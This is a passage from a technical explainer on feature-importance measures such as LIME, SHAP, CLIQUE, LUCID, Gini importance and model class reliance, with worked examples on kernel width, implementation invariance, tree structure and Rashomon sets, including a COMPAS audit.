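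The kernel width can reverse a coefficient's sign. The regression tree that Létoffé and colleagues used to criticise SHAP outputs −0.5 at (0, 0), 1.5 at (0, 1) and 1 whenever x1 = 1. At (1, 1), the LIME coefficient of x1 is 0.5 with equal weights, 0 when a = 1/3 and close to −0.5 in a very narrow neighbourhood. As the neighbourhood narrows, the coefficient of x2 falls from 1 towards 0. Only the narrow neighbourhood reflects that x1 = 1 fixes the output whatever the value of x2. Garreau and von Luxburg found a similar change of sign for a model fitted to wine data.

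### What tabular LIME converges to

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, without a penalty, the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of copies grows. With p bins per feature and equal weights, the limit is:

βj = p/(p − 1) · (E[f(x) | xj is in the input's bin] − E[f(x)])

Both averages are over LIME's sampling distribution, not the real data. Garreau and von Luxburg also show that a feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. If the model is a sum of curves, one for each feature, each coefficient depends only on that feature's curve.

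The bins can still distort LIME's explanation of a very simple model. In Example B, f(x) = x1 has a slope of 1 everywhere. With the default bins, the coefficient of X1 is about 0.44 when x1 lies between the median and the upper quartile, and about 1.84 when it lies above the upper quartile. Without bins or a penalty, the coefficient is 1 at every input. The coefficient of X2 is zero in both versions, and the correlation of 0.6 has no effect because LIME samples the features independently.

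With five bins instead of four, the coefficient of X1 is zero for any input in the middle bin, because the average of x1 in that bin equals its average over the other bins. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten features. For an input near the centre of the data, switching from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

All inputs that fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's output varies between them. Two nearly identical patients on opposite sides of a bin edge can get very different explanations.

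Garreau and von Luxburg state that all coefficients vanish as the kernel width approaches zero. This conflicts with their formula for linear models, which doesn't depend on the width, and with the limit of 1 in Example A. The ridge penalty is a more likely cause of the zeros in their plots. With the default 5,000 copies and a penalty constant of 1, the penalty multiplies the coefficients at (1, 1) by 1,250a/(1,250a + 1). It barely changes them at a = 0.25 but halves them at a = 0.0008. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also lists among LIME's weaknesses that the penalty dominates when the weights are small.

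### Near a decision boundary and far from one

LIME can show the direction of a nearby decision boundary. Its coefficients form a vector perpendicular to the boundary if the boundary is straight, the analyst explains labels of 0 and 1 without binning the features, and the weighted copies have a Gaussian distribution around the input with the same standard deviation s for every feature. The proportions of the coefficients then give the most direct way across the boundary.

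The size of the coefficients depends on the neighbourhood's width, s. On the boundary, their overall size is about 0.4/s, so it doubles when s is halved and grows without limit as s shrinks. At a distance of 3s from the boundary, the coefficients are about 90 times smaller, and only about one copy in 740 receives the other label. If no copy crosses the boundary, all coefficients are zero, and LIME doesn't show which feature would eventually change the label. Explaining the model's probabilities instead of its labels avoids this problem if the probabilities vary within the neighbourhood. *Regional Explanations* questions what a linear approximation means where the output jumps, as it often does when a model uses categorical features.

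With a wider neighbourhood, LIME may reach the classifier's boundary but approximate the wrong part of it. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) plotted LIME's linear boundaries for three predictions on data shaped like two half-moons. The lines did not follow the direction of the nearest part of the classifier's boundary, and for one input the line sloped the opposite way. LIME had sometimes approximated the boundary's overall shape instead.

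One remedy is to sample around the boundary. The GSLS method finds the nearest point with the other label and draws samples from a ball around that point. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) notes that this approach makes clear which part of the boundary the explanation concerns, but a single point may not be enough when the boundary lies in several directions.

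### Stability

Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs on the same input give different coefficients. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this by running LIME and KernelSHAP several times each on a random forest's predictions of whether 120 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Between runs, age's share of the total attribution typically moved by 0.0044 under LIME and 0.0009 under KernelSHAP, and the median rank correlation was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP. The top three features still usually stayed the same.

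The comparison favours KernelSHAP because it evaluated the forest on about 60,000 rows per explanation, while LIME used 5,000. If LIME's sampling error falls with the square root of the number of copies, using 60,000 copies would make that error about 3.5 times smaller and remove much of the difference. The results also come from one data set and mainly one model.

Because LIME's values vary between runs, an analyst who compares single runs before and after a change to the data could miss a real effect or mistake noise for one. Patel replaced people's ages with the midpoints of age bins, using six sets of bins. The change in KernelSHAP's value for age exceeded its usual variation between runs for all six sets, but the change in LIME's value did so for only two.

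A stable explanation may still fit the model poorly. In the same study, LIME's linear model typically explained only about 55% of the weighted variation in the forest's output without bins and 62% with them. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend reporting how well the linear model fits, because it can't describe strongly nonlinear behaviour near the input.

Narrowing the kernel may improve the fit but leaves fewer useful copies. With ten features and four bins each, only about one copy in 34,000 matches the input's bins on at least nine features, so a sample of 5,000 usually contains none. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* describes several remedies. GLIME draws its copies directly from the neighbourhood instead of giving distant ones less weight. OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances fit and stability. DLIME removes the sampling noise by clustering the data to define the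 neighbourhood, so repeated runs agree exactly, but a different clustering could still give a different explanation.

### Changing one feature at one input: CLIQUE and LUCID

Two newer local measures need neither a linear model nor a kernel. Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2026) propose one of them, CLIQUE, in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*. CLIQUE is related to permutation importance. It replaces a feature's value with each of about 25 quantiles of that feature, averages the loss over these replacements and subtracts the original loss. For each row, it uses a model trained without that row, so a set of CLIQUE values describes several models from one learner.

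With a perfect model and absolute error, CLIQUE gives each coin in Example A an importance of 0.5 at (1, 1). At (1, 0), x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 0.5, and at (0, 0) both get 0. A feature always gets zero at any point where changing it alone cannot change the output.

Bladen and colleagues tested this property with a continuous version of Example A. The outcome was 1 when two features both exceeded −1/3, and a third feature had no effect. They trained random forests on 400 rows and examined the region where the second feature was too low for the first to matter. With each method's largest value scaled to 1, the first feature's average absolute importance there was 0.009 for CLIQUE, 0.232 for SHAP and 0.411 for LIME. LIME used its default kernel width. It recovered the pattern more clearly with much smaller widths, but they know of no accepted way to choose the width when the true pattern is unknown.

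"Conditional" in CLIQUE's name refers to interactions, not conditional distributions. CLIQUE's replacement values do not depend on the other features, so it can create unrealistic rows, as Bladen and colleagues acknowledge.

LUCID, by Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), does account for dependence, by redrawing the feature given the others. It measures the average squared change in the prediction, without using the true outcome:

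LUCID(x) = E[(f(X̃j, x−j) − f(x))²] = Var[f(X̃j, x−j)] + (f(x) − E[f(X̃j, x−j)])²

The variance measures how much the prediction varies over plausible values of the feature. The other term measures how unusual the actual prediction is compared with the predictions at those values, and equals a local version of LOCO with an ideal reduced model. In Example B, LUCID for X1 is 0.64 + (x1 − 0.6 · x2)². This is 0.64 at (1.2, 2), where x1 has its expected value, and 1.13 at (0.5, 2). Its average over the population is 1.28, which is the conditional importance.

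Wang and colleagues compared LUCID with LIME and SHAP on a model with three independent standard Gaussian features that outputs x1 when x3 is positive and x2 otherwise. LIME, SHAP, conditional SHAP and local LOCO all gave X1 nonzero importance at every input where the model did not use it, whereas LUCID gave zero. The table shows the exact values for X1. The LIME value is the slope of a linear fit that weights all samples equally and does not bin the features.

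| Measure | When x3 > 0 | When x3 ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP | 0.75 · x1 | 0.25 · x1 |
| LUCID | x1² + 1 | 0 |

LIME's linear model cannot represent the switch at x3 = 0. As in the earlier model with three binary features, SHAP gives x1 credit for cases where x3 is unknown. The test supports using LUCID to find out whether changing x1 alone could alter this prediction, but SHAP was not designed to answer that question. Wang and colleagues also left LIME at its default settings, and a narrower kernel would bring LIME's slope close to 0 or 1 away from the switch. The features were independent, so the test does not show any benefit from accounting for dependence between features.

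Another experiment tests dependent features, but it compares LUCID with CLIQUE instead of LIME or SHAP. With two Gaussian features, a correlation of 0.9 and the model f(x) = x1, the mean squared error from the exact LUCID values was 0.004 for Wang and colleagues' estimator and 4.460 for CLIQUE. CLIQUE was not designed to estimate those values, so its error shows how much the two definitions differ under correlation and is not evidence that CLIQUE fails at its own task. In the experiment with independent features, CLIQUE was closer to the exact values, with an error of 0.001 compared with 0.022 for Wang and colleagues' estimator.

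Estimating local values also requires a better sampler than estimating global ones. Wang and colleagues simulated a feature X1 that, given x2, has mean 0 and standard deviation |x2|. For f(x) = x1, the correct LUCID value is x1² + x2². Shuffling residuals gives x1² + 1 because it uses the same spread at every x2. Both average 2 over the population, so the global importance can be correct even when the values at individual inputs are wrong.

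Like conditional importance, LUCID can be zero for a feature that the model uses, so Wang and colleagues also redraw related features as a group. In a model of bicycle rentals, the joint importance of temperature, humidity and season during the evening rush hour was much larger than the sum of their separate values.

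## Do the measures evaluate only the decision boundary?

Permutation importance, conditional importance, SHAP and LIME can all be computed from a model's outputs at chosen inputs. In their paper on decision trees, McTavish and colleagues say that these measures and LOCO are "invariant to predictive equivalence, because they evaluate only the decision boundary". Invariance here means that two trees that assign the same label to every input get the same importances. This is true for the trees in the paper, which output only labels, as long as the analyst keeps everything else the same. But the stated reason is too strong, because most of these measures also depend on the scores, the data and the loss, and LOCO depends on the learner. One popular algorithm for SHAP even depends on the order in which a tree tests its features.

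### Why two copies of a function get the same importance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed an axiom called implementation invariance. Two neural networks are functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, and the axiom requires an attribution method, which divides one output among the features, to give both networks identical attributions. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't refer to how the network computes the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states the axiom more generally, as the requirement that attributions depend only on the mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs.

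Two neural networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. For example, some hidden units output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the network's outputs. A measure that used only the incoming weights would change tenfold.

Any procedure that uses the model only by querying it satisfies the axiom. Suppose that f and f′ agree at every input, and that an analyst runs the same procedure on both with the same data, settings and random seed:

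1. The procedure chooses its first query before it has any output from the model, so both models receive the same input.
2. Both models return the same output.
3. Each later query depends only on the data, the settings, the seed and the earlier outputs. These are the same for both models, so all later queries and outputs match too.
4. The importance depends on the same information, so both models get the same number.

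With different seeds, the two numbers may differ, but only as much as two runs on a single model would.

The proof requires the models to agree at every input on which the procedure evaluates them, even if that input never occurs in the data. That is why shuffling gave different importances for the earlier models x1, 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 and 3x1 − 2x2, which agree only when x2 equals x1. If the redrawing is correct, conditional importance is the same for any models that agree on all inputs that can occur.

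A method can also satisfy the axiom while using a model's internal workings. Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients, which adds up the network's slopes along a straight line from a baseline input to the input of interest. These slopes are properties of the function, although software computes them by working backwards through the layers. In *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, Cai and Wunder (2023) obtained similar attributions for image classifiers from 5,000 queries without access to the networks' internals.

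DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation also work backwards through a network, but they replace slopes with finite differences, which don't generally obey the chain rule. The attributions can therefore depend on the network's intermediate steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that both methods violate the axiom. The proof also doesn't cover Neural Interaction Detection, which *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes as looking for interactions in a network's weight matrices.

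### Gini importance in equivalent trees

Gini importance violates the axiom even in Example A. A quarter of the rows have Y = 1, so the Gini impurity at the root is 2 · 0.25 · 0.75 = 0.375. Suppose the tree tests x1 first. Half of the rows go to a leaf where Y is always 0. The others go to a node where Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which has an impurity of 0.5. The average impurity falls to 0.25, so x1 gets an importance of 0.125. The test of x2 then removes the remaining 0.25.

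| Tree | Gini importance of x1 | Gini importance of x2 | Permutation importance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests x1 first | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tests x2 first | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

With two classes, Gini impurity is twice the variance of the outcome, so each tree's Gini values are twice the reductions in squared error from learning the coins in that tree's order. SAGE averages these reductions over both orders. Averaging the Gini values over both trees therefore gives 0.1875 per coin, twice the SAGE value of 0.09375.

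The problem grows with the number of features. McTavish and colleagues simulated 12 fair coins and an outcome equal to the product of the first ten. They fitted three trees using different random seeds, and the trees were predictively equivalent. The Gini importance of each coin varied widely between the trees, and some useful coins were hard to tell apart from the two irrelevant ones.

When a coin shows 0, the outcome must be 0 and that branch ends, so the tree tests the ten coins in a single chain. Each coin's Gini importance is twice that of the coin before it, rising from 1/1,023 of the total (about 0.1%) at the root to about 50% for the last coin. Under 0/1 loss, each coin's permutation importance is 1/1,024, whatever its position in the chain.

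### The same labels with different scores

Two classifiers can have the same decision boundary and still get different importances. In Example A, a model could give a score of 0.6 at (1, 1) and 0.4 everywhere else. At a cut-off of 0.5, it would assign the same labels as the original model, whose scores are 1 and 0.

The new model's score is 0.4 + 0.2 · x1 · x2, which is always 0.4 away from the true outcome, so the squared error is 0.16. Shuffling x1 gives a quarter of the rows the wrong score, which raises their squared error to 0.36. Permutation importance is therefore 0.25 · (0.36 − 0.16) = 0.05, down from 0.25. The SHAP values also shrink to a fifth, because the coefficient of x1 · x2 is now 0.2.

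| Measure for x1 | Scores of 1 and 0 | Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, 0/1 loss | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Permutation importance, cross-entropy in bits | Infinite | 0.15 |
| SHAP value at (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| SAGE value, squared error | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| LIME coefficient at (1, 1), with a = 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

If a model's scores change but its decision boundary does not, only permutation importance under 0/1 loss stays the same, because it is computed from the predicted labels rather than the scores. SHAP and LIME would also stay the same if the analyst used them to explain the predicted labels.

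A feature can also affect the scores without affecting the boundary. Suppose a model's inputs, x1 and x2, are fair coin flips coded as 0 or 1, and its score is 0.1 + 0.5x1 + 0.3x2. At a cut-off of 0.5, its label always equals x1. The SHAP value of x2 is 0.15 when x2 = 1 and −0.15 when x2 = 0, but it would be zero if the analyst explained the labels instead of the scores.

Decision trees have this problem too, because software often scores a leaf by the share of its training rows that are in class 1. Suppose the four inputs are equally common, and the true probability of class 1 is 0.1 at (0, 0), 0.3 at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 0.9 at (1, 1). A tree can test x1 first and then test x2 only when x1 = 1. Its leaf for x1 = 0 combines (0, 0) and (0, 1) and has a score of 0.2. Another tree can do the same with the features swapped.

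| Tree | Score at (0, 0) | Score at (0, 1) | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (1, 1) | SHAP value of x1 at (1, 1) | SHAP value of x2 at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests x1 first | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| Tests x2 first | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.275 |

The trees give the same label to every input, but exact marginal SHAP ranks the features in opposite orders. This doesn't contradict the proof, since the trees' scores differ. Trees like these are realistic. McTavish and colleagues use a learner in their experiments that minimises the share of wrong labels plus a penalty for each leaf. With such a learner, a split that leaves every label unchanged would increase the penalty without reducing the share of wrong labels.

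### The same function with different data

Importances can change even when the whole function stays the same. In the table, the model is always x1 · x2 from Example A, and X1 is always a fair coin independent of X2, but the probability that X2 equals 1 varies. The permutation importances use 0/1 loss.

| Share of rows with x2 = 1 | Permutation importance of x1 | Permutation importance of x2 | SHAP value of x1 at (1, 1) | SHAP value of x2 at (1, 1) |
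|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The decision boundary is the same in every row of the table, but x2 has about twice the permutation importance of x1 when x2 = 1 is rare, and none when everyone has x2 = 1. The SHAP values also change, even though the input is still (1, 1), because the analyst draws the background rows from a different population.

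These differences don't violate implementation invariance, because the axiom applies to two models compared on the same data. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) states this condition explicitly, requiring a fair comparison to use the same explanation setup for both models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists parts of such a setup, including the value function for SHAP, the reference input for integrated gradients and the neighbourhood for LIME. For measures that compare losses, the setup also includes the loss and the true outcomes.

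The corrected scores of Létoffé and colleagues come closer to measuring the boundary alone, because they depend only on which sets of features guarantee the label. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, prove that these scores are the same for any two predictively equivalent classifiers. At (1, 1), both coins get 0.5 in all three populations, as long as x2 = 0 remains a possible input.

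### The same function from different learners

The proof doesn't cover LOCO, which Fisher and colleagues call algorithm reliance, because LOCO trains a second model as well as querying the first. Two learners can produce the same function when trained on all the features but different functions when one feature is left out.

Suppose two tree learners both return x1 · x2 in Example A. One outputs the average outcome in each leaf, and the other always outputs 0 or 1. Without x1, the first learner outputs 0.5 when x2 = 1, while the second must output either 0 or 1. Under squared error, the LOCO of x1 is therefore 0.125 for the first learner and 0.25 for the second.

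McTavish and colleagues are still right about LOCO in the narrower case where two equivalent trees come from the same learner and the analyst uses the same retrained model for both. The two trees then get the same LOCO values. An analyst who has only the fitted model and doesn't know the training procedure cannot determine its LOCO values.

### Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the structure of the tree

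SHAP satisfies implementation invariance in both its marginal and its conditional version, but path-dependent TreeSHAP does not. This algorithm estimates a tree's expected output from the tree itself, without a background data set. It takes the input down the tree as follows:

- At a split on a known feature, it follows the input's branch.
- At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages the results. The weight of each branch is the share of the node's training rows that went that way.

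*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* demonstrates the problem with a function of two features between −1 and 1:

| Region | Share of the data | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x1 < 0, x2 < 0 | 33% | 2.03 |
| x1 > 0, x2 < 0 | 1% | 2.03 |
| x1 < 0, x2 > 0 | 27% | 1 |
| x1 > 0, x2 > 0 | 39% | 2 |

Two trees compute this function, one testing x1 first and the other testing x2 first. For an input with x1 < 0 and x2 > 0, the output is 1. The average output is about 1.74, so the SHAP values for this input must add up to −0.74.

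Suppose the algorithm is given only the value of x2. In the tree that tests x2 first, it moves to the node for x2 > 0, which contains 66% of the rows, and averages the outputs 1 and 2 with weights of 27/66 and 39/66. This gives 1.59. In the tree that tests x1 first, it takes both branches at the root, with weights of 60% and 40%, and follows x2 > 0 on each side to the outputs 1 and 2. Their weighted average is 1.40.

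| Method | Expected output, only x1 known | Expected output, only x2 known | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests x1 first | 1.57 | 1.40 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests x2 first | 1.35 | 1.59 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Marginal, either tree | 1.35 | 1.40 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree | 1.57 | 1.59 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

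The conditional values assume that only the sign of each feature is informative about the other. The table shows that each tree mixes the conditional and marginal definitions. If the feature at the root is known, the algorithm follows the branch that matches its value, so the later weights are conditional on that feature. If only the other feature is known, the algorithm has already weighted the branches at the root without using it, so the result is marginal. Swapping the order of the tests swaps which feature is treated conditionally and which is treated marginally.

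x2 has the larger absolute effect in the tree that tests x1 first, and x1 has the larger absolute effect in the tree that tests x2 first. The paper ranks features by signed values, which swaps the top feature in each tree, but the trees disagree under either ranking. The region contains 27% of the data, so the top feature differs between the trees for at least 27% of inputs.

The paper's numbers were chosen so that a learner could plausibly return either tree. The variance of the output is about 0.203 before any split. A first split on x1 reduces it to 0.158, and one on x2 reduces it to 0.160. A slightly different training sample could therefore change which feature the learner splits on first.

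Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, give an example in which even the sign of a feature's value depends on the order of the tree's splits. Their function outputs 10 when two features are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. Both are low in 20% of the rows, both are high in 60%, and each mixed combination makes up 10%. At an input where both are low, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives x1 a value of 4.25 if the tree tests x1 first and −1.25 if it tests x2 first. The marginal value is 1.5 for both trees. More data would not remove the difference, because the path-dependent values approach 4.25 and −1.25 as the sample grows.

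According to Liu and colleagues, the libraries XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent variant. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* reports that the Python package shap offers both variants and defaults to the marginal one, which it calls "interventional". Analysts should report which variant they used, because two programs may give different SHAP values for the same trees.

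Liu and colleagues also measured how much the choice matters on real data. They trained XGBoost models on 96 data sets and split each model's function into effects of single features and interactions, from which SHAP values can be calculated. They then compared the importance of the largest effects under the path-dependent method and under FastPD, their own algorithm, which computes the marginal averages exactly for a given background sample. The two methods' results differed by more than 30% in 33 data sets. Running FastPD with only 100 background rows caused differences that large in nine data sets. The path-dependent approximation therefore seems to cause large errors more often than a small background sample does.

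When the features are independent, path-dependent TreeSHAP approaches the marginal values. In Example A, it gives each coin 0.375 at (1, 1) in both trees, so the example doesn't show the problem. An older method by Saabas gives different values for the two trees even in this example. It credits each feature on the input's path with the change in the average output at that feature's split. At (1, 1), it gives 0.25 to x1 and 0.5 to x2 in the tree that tests x1 first, and the reverse in the other tree.

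### Checking a measure for invariance

The example from Liu and colleagues makes a convenient test of any software, because its features are dependent and the correct values are easy to calculate:

1. Create 2,500 rows with two binary features: 500 at (0, 0), 250 at (0, 1), 250 at (1, 0) and 1,500 at (1, 1). Set the outcome to 10 if the features are equal and −5 otherwise.
2. Fit regression trees of depth two with different random seeds until one tests x1 first and another tests x2 first. The features tie at the root, so the learner's choice is arbitrary.
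3. Confirm that both trees give the correct output for all four inputs.
4. Compute the importance of x1 for both trees with the same data, loss, background rows and seed.

The table shows the expected results. The SHAP values are for the input (0, 0), and the permutation importance is the average over many shuffles.

| Measure for x1 | Tree tests x1 first | Tree tests x2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in variance at its splits | 1.7 | 34.3 |
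| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 4.25 | −1.25 |
| Marginal SHAP | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 94.5 | 94.5 |

If a measure gives the two trees different values under the same settings, it depends on the structure of the tree. Identical values are weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the values could still differ for another pair of trees.

To run the test on a tree from a real project, the analyst needs a second tree that computes the same function. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* describes one way to build it, by adding splits until all nodes at the same depth use the same feature and threshold, and copying the original outputs to the new leaves.

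Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give an exact test of whether two classification trees are predictively equivalent, meaning that they assign the same label to every input. The test compares each path in one tree with every path in the other that ends in a different label. The trees are equivalent if and only if no input can follow both paths in any of these pairs. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's program took 3.7 seconds to compare trees of 1,203 nodes.

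McTavish and colleagues instead simplify each tree to a logical formula and compare the formulas. This can take exponential time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev built a 45-node tree to be difficult, and the simplification software had not finished on it after 150,000 seconds. They also warn that a function can have several shortest formulas, so the comparison could miss an equivalence unless the software always returns the same one. McTavish and colleagues require their procedure to be deterministic for this reason.

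An analyst can also check whether a measure depends on a classifier's scores by replacing each score s with 0.5 + 0.2 · (s − 0.5) and computing the importances again. In Example A, this turns scores of 1 and 0 into 0.6 and 0.4. Every label stays the same at a cut-off of 0.5, so the boundary doesn't move and any change in the importances comes from the scores.

### Is invariance desirable?

The main argument for invariance is that differences in implementation are often accidental. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network may have more parameters than it needs to represent a function, so training from different starting points can produce different parameter values for the same function. A change in attribution for this reason would give the user no information about the network's behaviour.

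This can matter legally because, as *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* notes, US lenders must tell applicants the main factors behind a rejection. Suppose two lenders use trees that compute the same function but test the features in different orders. With path-dependent TreeSHAP, the lenders could give the same applicant different main reasons, even though they would make the same decision on every possible application.

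Speed is now a weaker reason to give up invariance. In a test by Liu and colleagues with 20 trees and 8,000 rows, path-dependent TreeSHAP took 0.09 seconds and FastPD took 1.26 seconds. Path-dependent TreeSHAP was 14 times faster, but few analysts would notice a difference of about a second.

A better argument against invariance is that the order of the tests can matter when people use a tree. Suppose that x1 in Example A is a scan that costs $100 and x2 is a blood test that costs $10. Clinicians who follow the tree that starts with x1 order the scan for every patient and the blood test for half of them, at an average cost of $105 per patient. The other tree makes the same predictions at an average cost of $60. A hospital manager would want a measure that distinguishes these trees.

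Gini importance does distinguish them, but misleadingly. In the tree that uses the scan for every patient, the scan's Gini importance is only half that of the blood test. The share of patients who need each measurement, 100% for the scan and 50% for the blood test, would be more useful to the manager.

An analyst also need not check a tree's features in the order the tree shows them. McTavish and colleagues used their logical formulas to predict the label whenever the known features already determined it. When each value had a 50% chance of being missing, this method could classify between 2.4 and 3.9 times as many cases as following the tree from the root, across four data sets. They also trained a program to choose which feature to obtain next. This lowered the average cost on all four data sets without changing any prediction. The cost therefore depends on how the tree is used, which an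 analyst can measure and improve separately from the features' importance to the function.

Implementation invariance isn't enough to make a measure good, since a measure that gave every feature an importance of 1 would satisfy it. Reasonable measures that satisfy it can also disagree, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. The function is min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller value along the whole line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective.

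## Measuring importance over many equally accurate models

Models that predict equally well can get very different permutation importances if they compute different functions, although two trees that compute the same function get the same ones. An explanation of only one model may therefore reflect chance in training. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) warns that researchers with identical data can reach different conclusions about which variables matter, and that changing a single observation can alter an estimate.

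Breiman called the existence of many good but different models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The earlier models x1 and 3x1 − 2x2 are an extreme case. When X2 is a copy of X1, they make the same predictions on real data, but their permutation importances for X1 are 2 and 18.

### The range among good models

Fisher and colleagues therefore study all the good models in a class together. The analyst chooses a class F, such as all linear models, a reference model f_ref and a margin ε. The Rashomon set contains every model whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference model:

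R(ε) = {f in F : e_orig(f) ≤ e_orig(f_ref) + ε}

Model class reliance is the range of model reliance (the ratio of shuffled to original loss) within this set:

[lowest MR(f) in R(ε), highest MR(f) in R(ε)]

The reference model can be a rule already in use, such as an emergency room's flowchart for judging injuries, or a model trained on separate data. If the upper limit is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, so an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lower limit is high, every good model relies heavily on it. The range depends on the class and the margin, but not on the algorithm used to fit the models.

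Example B shows how correlation widens the range. Suppose σ² = 1, the class contains all linear models without an intercept, and the margin is 0.1, or 10% of the lowest possible loss. The table gives the range of permutation importance as a difference in squared error.

| Correlation between X1 and X2 | Importance of X1 | Importance of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.01 to 3.29 | −0.04 to 0.15 |
| 0.99 | −0.04 to 20.8 | −0.05 to 9.9 |

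At a correlation of 0.6, every good model relies on X1. At 0.99, some good models ignore it, while others are close to 3.2x1 − 2.2x2 and rely on it heavily. The highest importance values come from extrapolating to rows where x1 and x2 differ widely. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version of the range, which redraws the feature given the other features instead of shuffling it. In this example, at a correlation of 0.99, it lowers the upper limit for X1 from 20.8 to 0.13.

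### Computing the limits

A Rashomon set of linear models is infinite, so an analyst can't check its members one by one. Fisher and colleagues search for the limits indirectly. For a chosen number γ, let h be the lowest value of γ · e_orig(f) + e_switch(f) over the whole class, where e_switch is the loss after shuffling. Every model then satisfies e_switch(f) ≥ h − γ · e_orig(f). If h is not negative, dividing by the original loss gives a lower bound for every model whose loss is at most Lmax:

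MR(f) ≥ h / Lmax − γ

A binary search over γ finds the tightest bound. A similar search gives the upper limit by minimising e_orig(f) + γ · e_switch(f) for negative values of γ.

For linear models under squared error, both losses are quadratic functions of the coefficients, so each step of the search minimises a quadratic function. Limiting the size of the coefficients adds one quadratic constraint, which existing methods can handle. The same approach works for kernel regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to a set of reference points. Computing the range for neural networks was an open problem when Fisher and colleagues wrote.

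The limits must also be estimated from a sample. Fisher and colleagues prove bounds on the error, but find them too wide for practical use and resample the data instead. In simulations, they used linear models to estimate how much a curved function relied on each of two features. With moderate curvature, their intervals for the range still contained the true reliance at the intended rate, while ordinary bootstrap intervals for a single model did so less often than intended. With stronger curvature, both fell short of that rate. The intervals for the range were also about two to four times wider than those for a single model.

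### What COMPAS could depend on

The range can help an auditor who can see a model's scores but not the model. Fisher and colleagues used it to study COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending whose workings are secret. Using data on 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they predicted each person's COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the person reoffended.

They used 500 defendants to choose a class of kernel regressions and train a reference model, and the other 2,873 to measure reliance. The margin was 10% of the cross-validated loss. They shuffled the features in two groups:

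| Measure | Race and sex | Age, prior offences and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Model reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Loss ratio after retraining without the group | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

In the held-out data, shuffling race and sex raised the loss of a good model by at most 56%, while shuffling the other group raised it by at least 77%. This supports the conclusion that race and sex were probably not the dominant factors. The evidence is less clear after allowing for sampling error, because the bootstrap intervals for the two groups overlap between increases of 62% and 73%.

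Applying these results to COMPAS requires assuming that the class contains a good model that relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS relies on that group or on unmeasured proxies for it. No one can check this assumption without access to the program. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race when police arrest some racial groups disproportionately often. Any reliance on race through prior convictions would count towards the group that contains prior convictions, so the low range for race and sex doesn't show that COMPAS is free of racial bias.

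### Resampling the data as well

A range shows which importances are possible but not how common they are among good models. It can also change sharply with the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 resamples of a simulated data set with 124 rows and found the Rashomon set of decision trees for each. The sets ranged in size from ten trees to more than ten thousand. The importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, where some good trees did not rely on it, and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where all of them relied on it.

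Their Rashomon importance distribution combines the resamples:

1. Draw a new data set of the same size from the original rows, with replacement.
2. Find every model in its Rashomon set.
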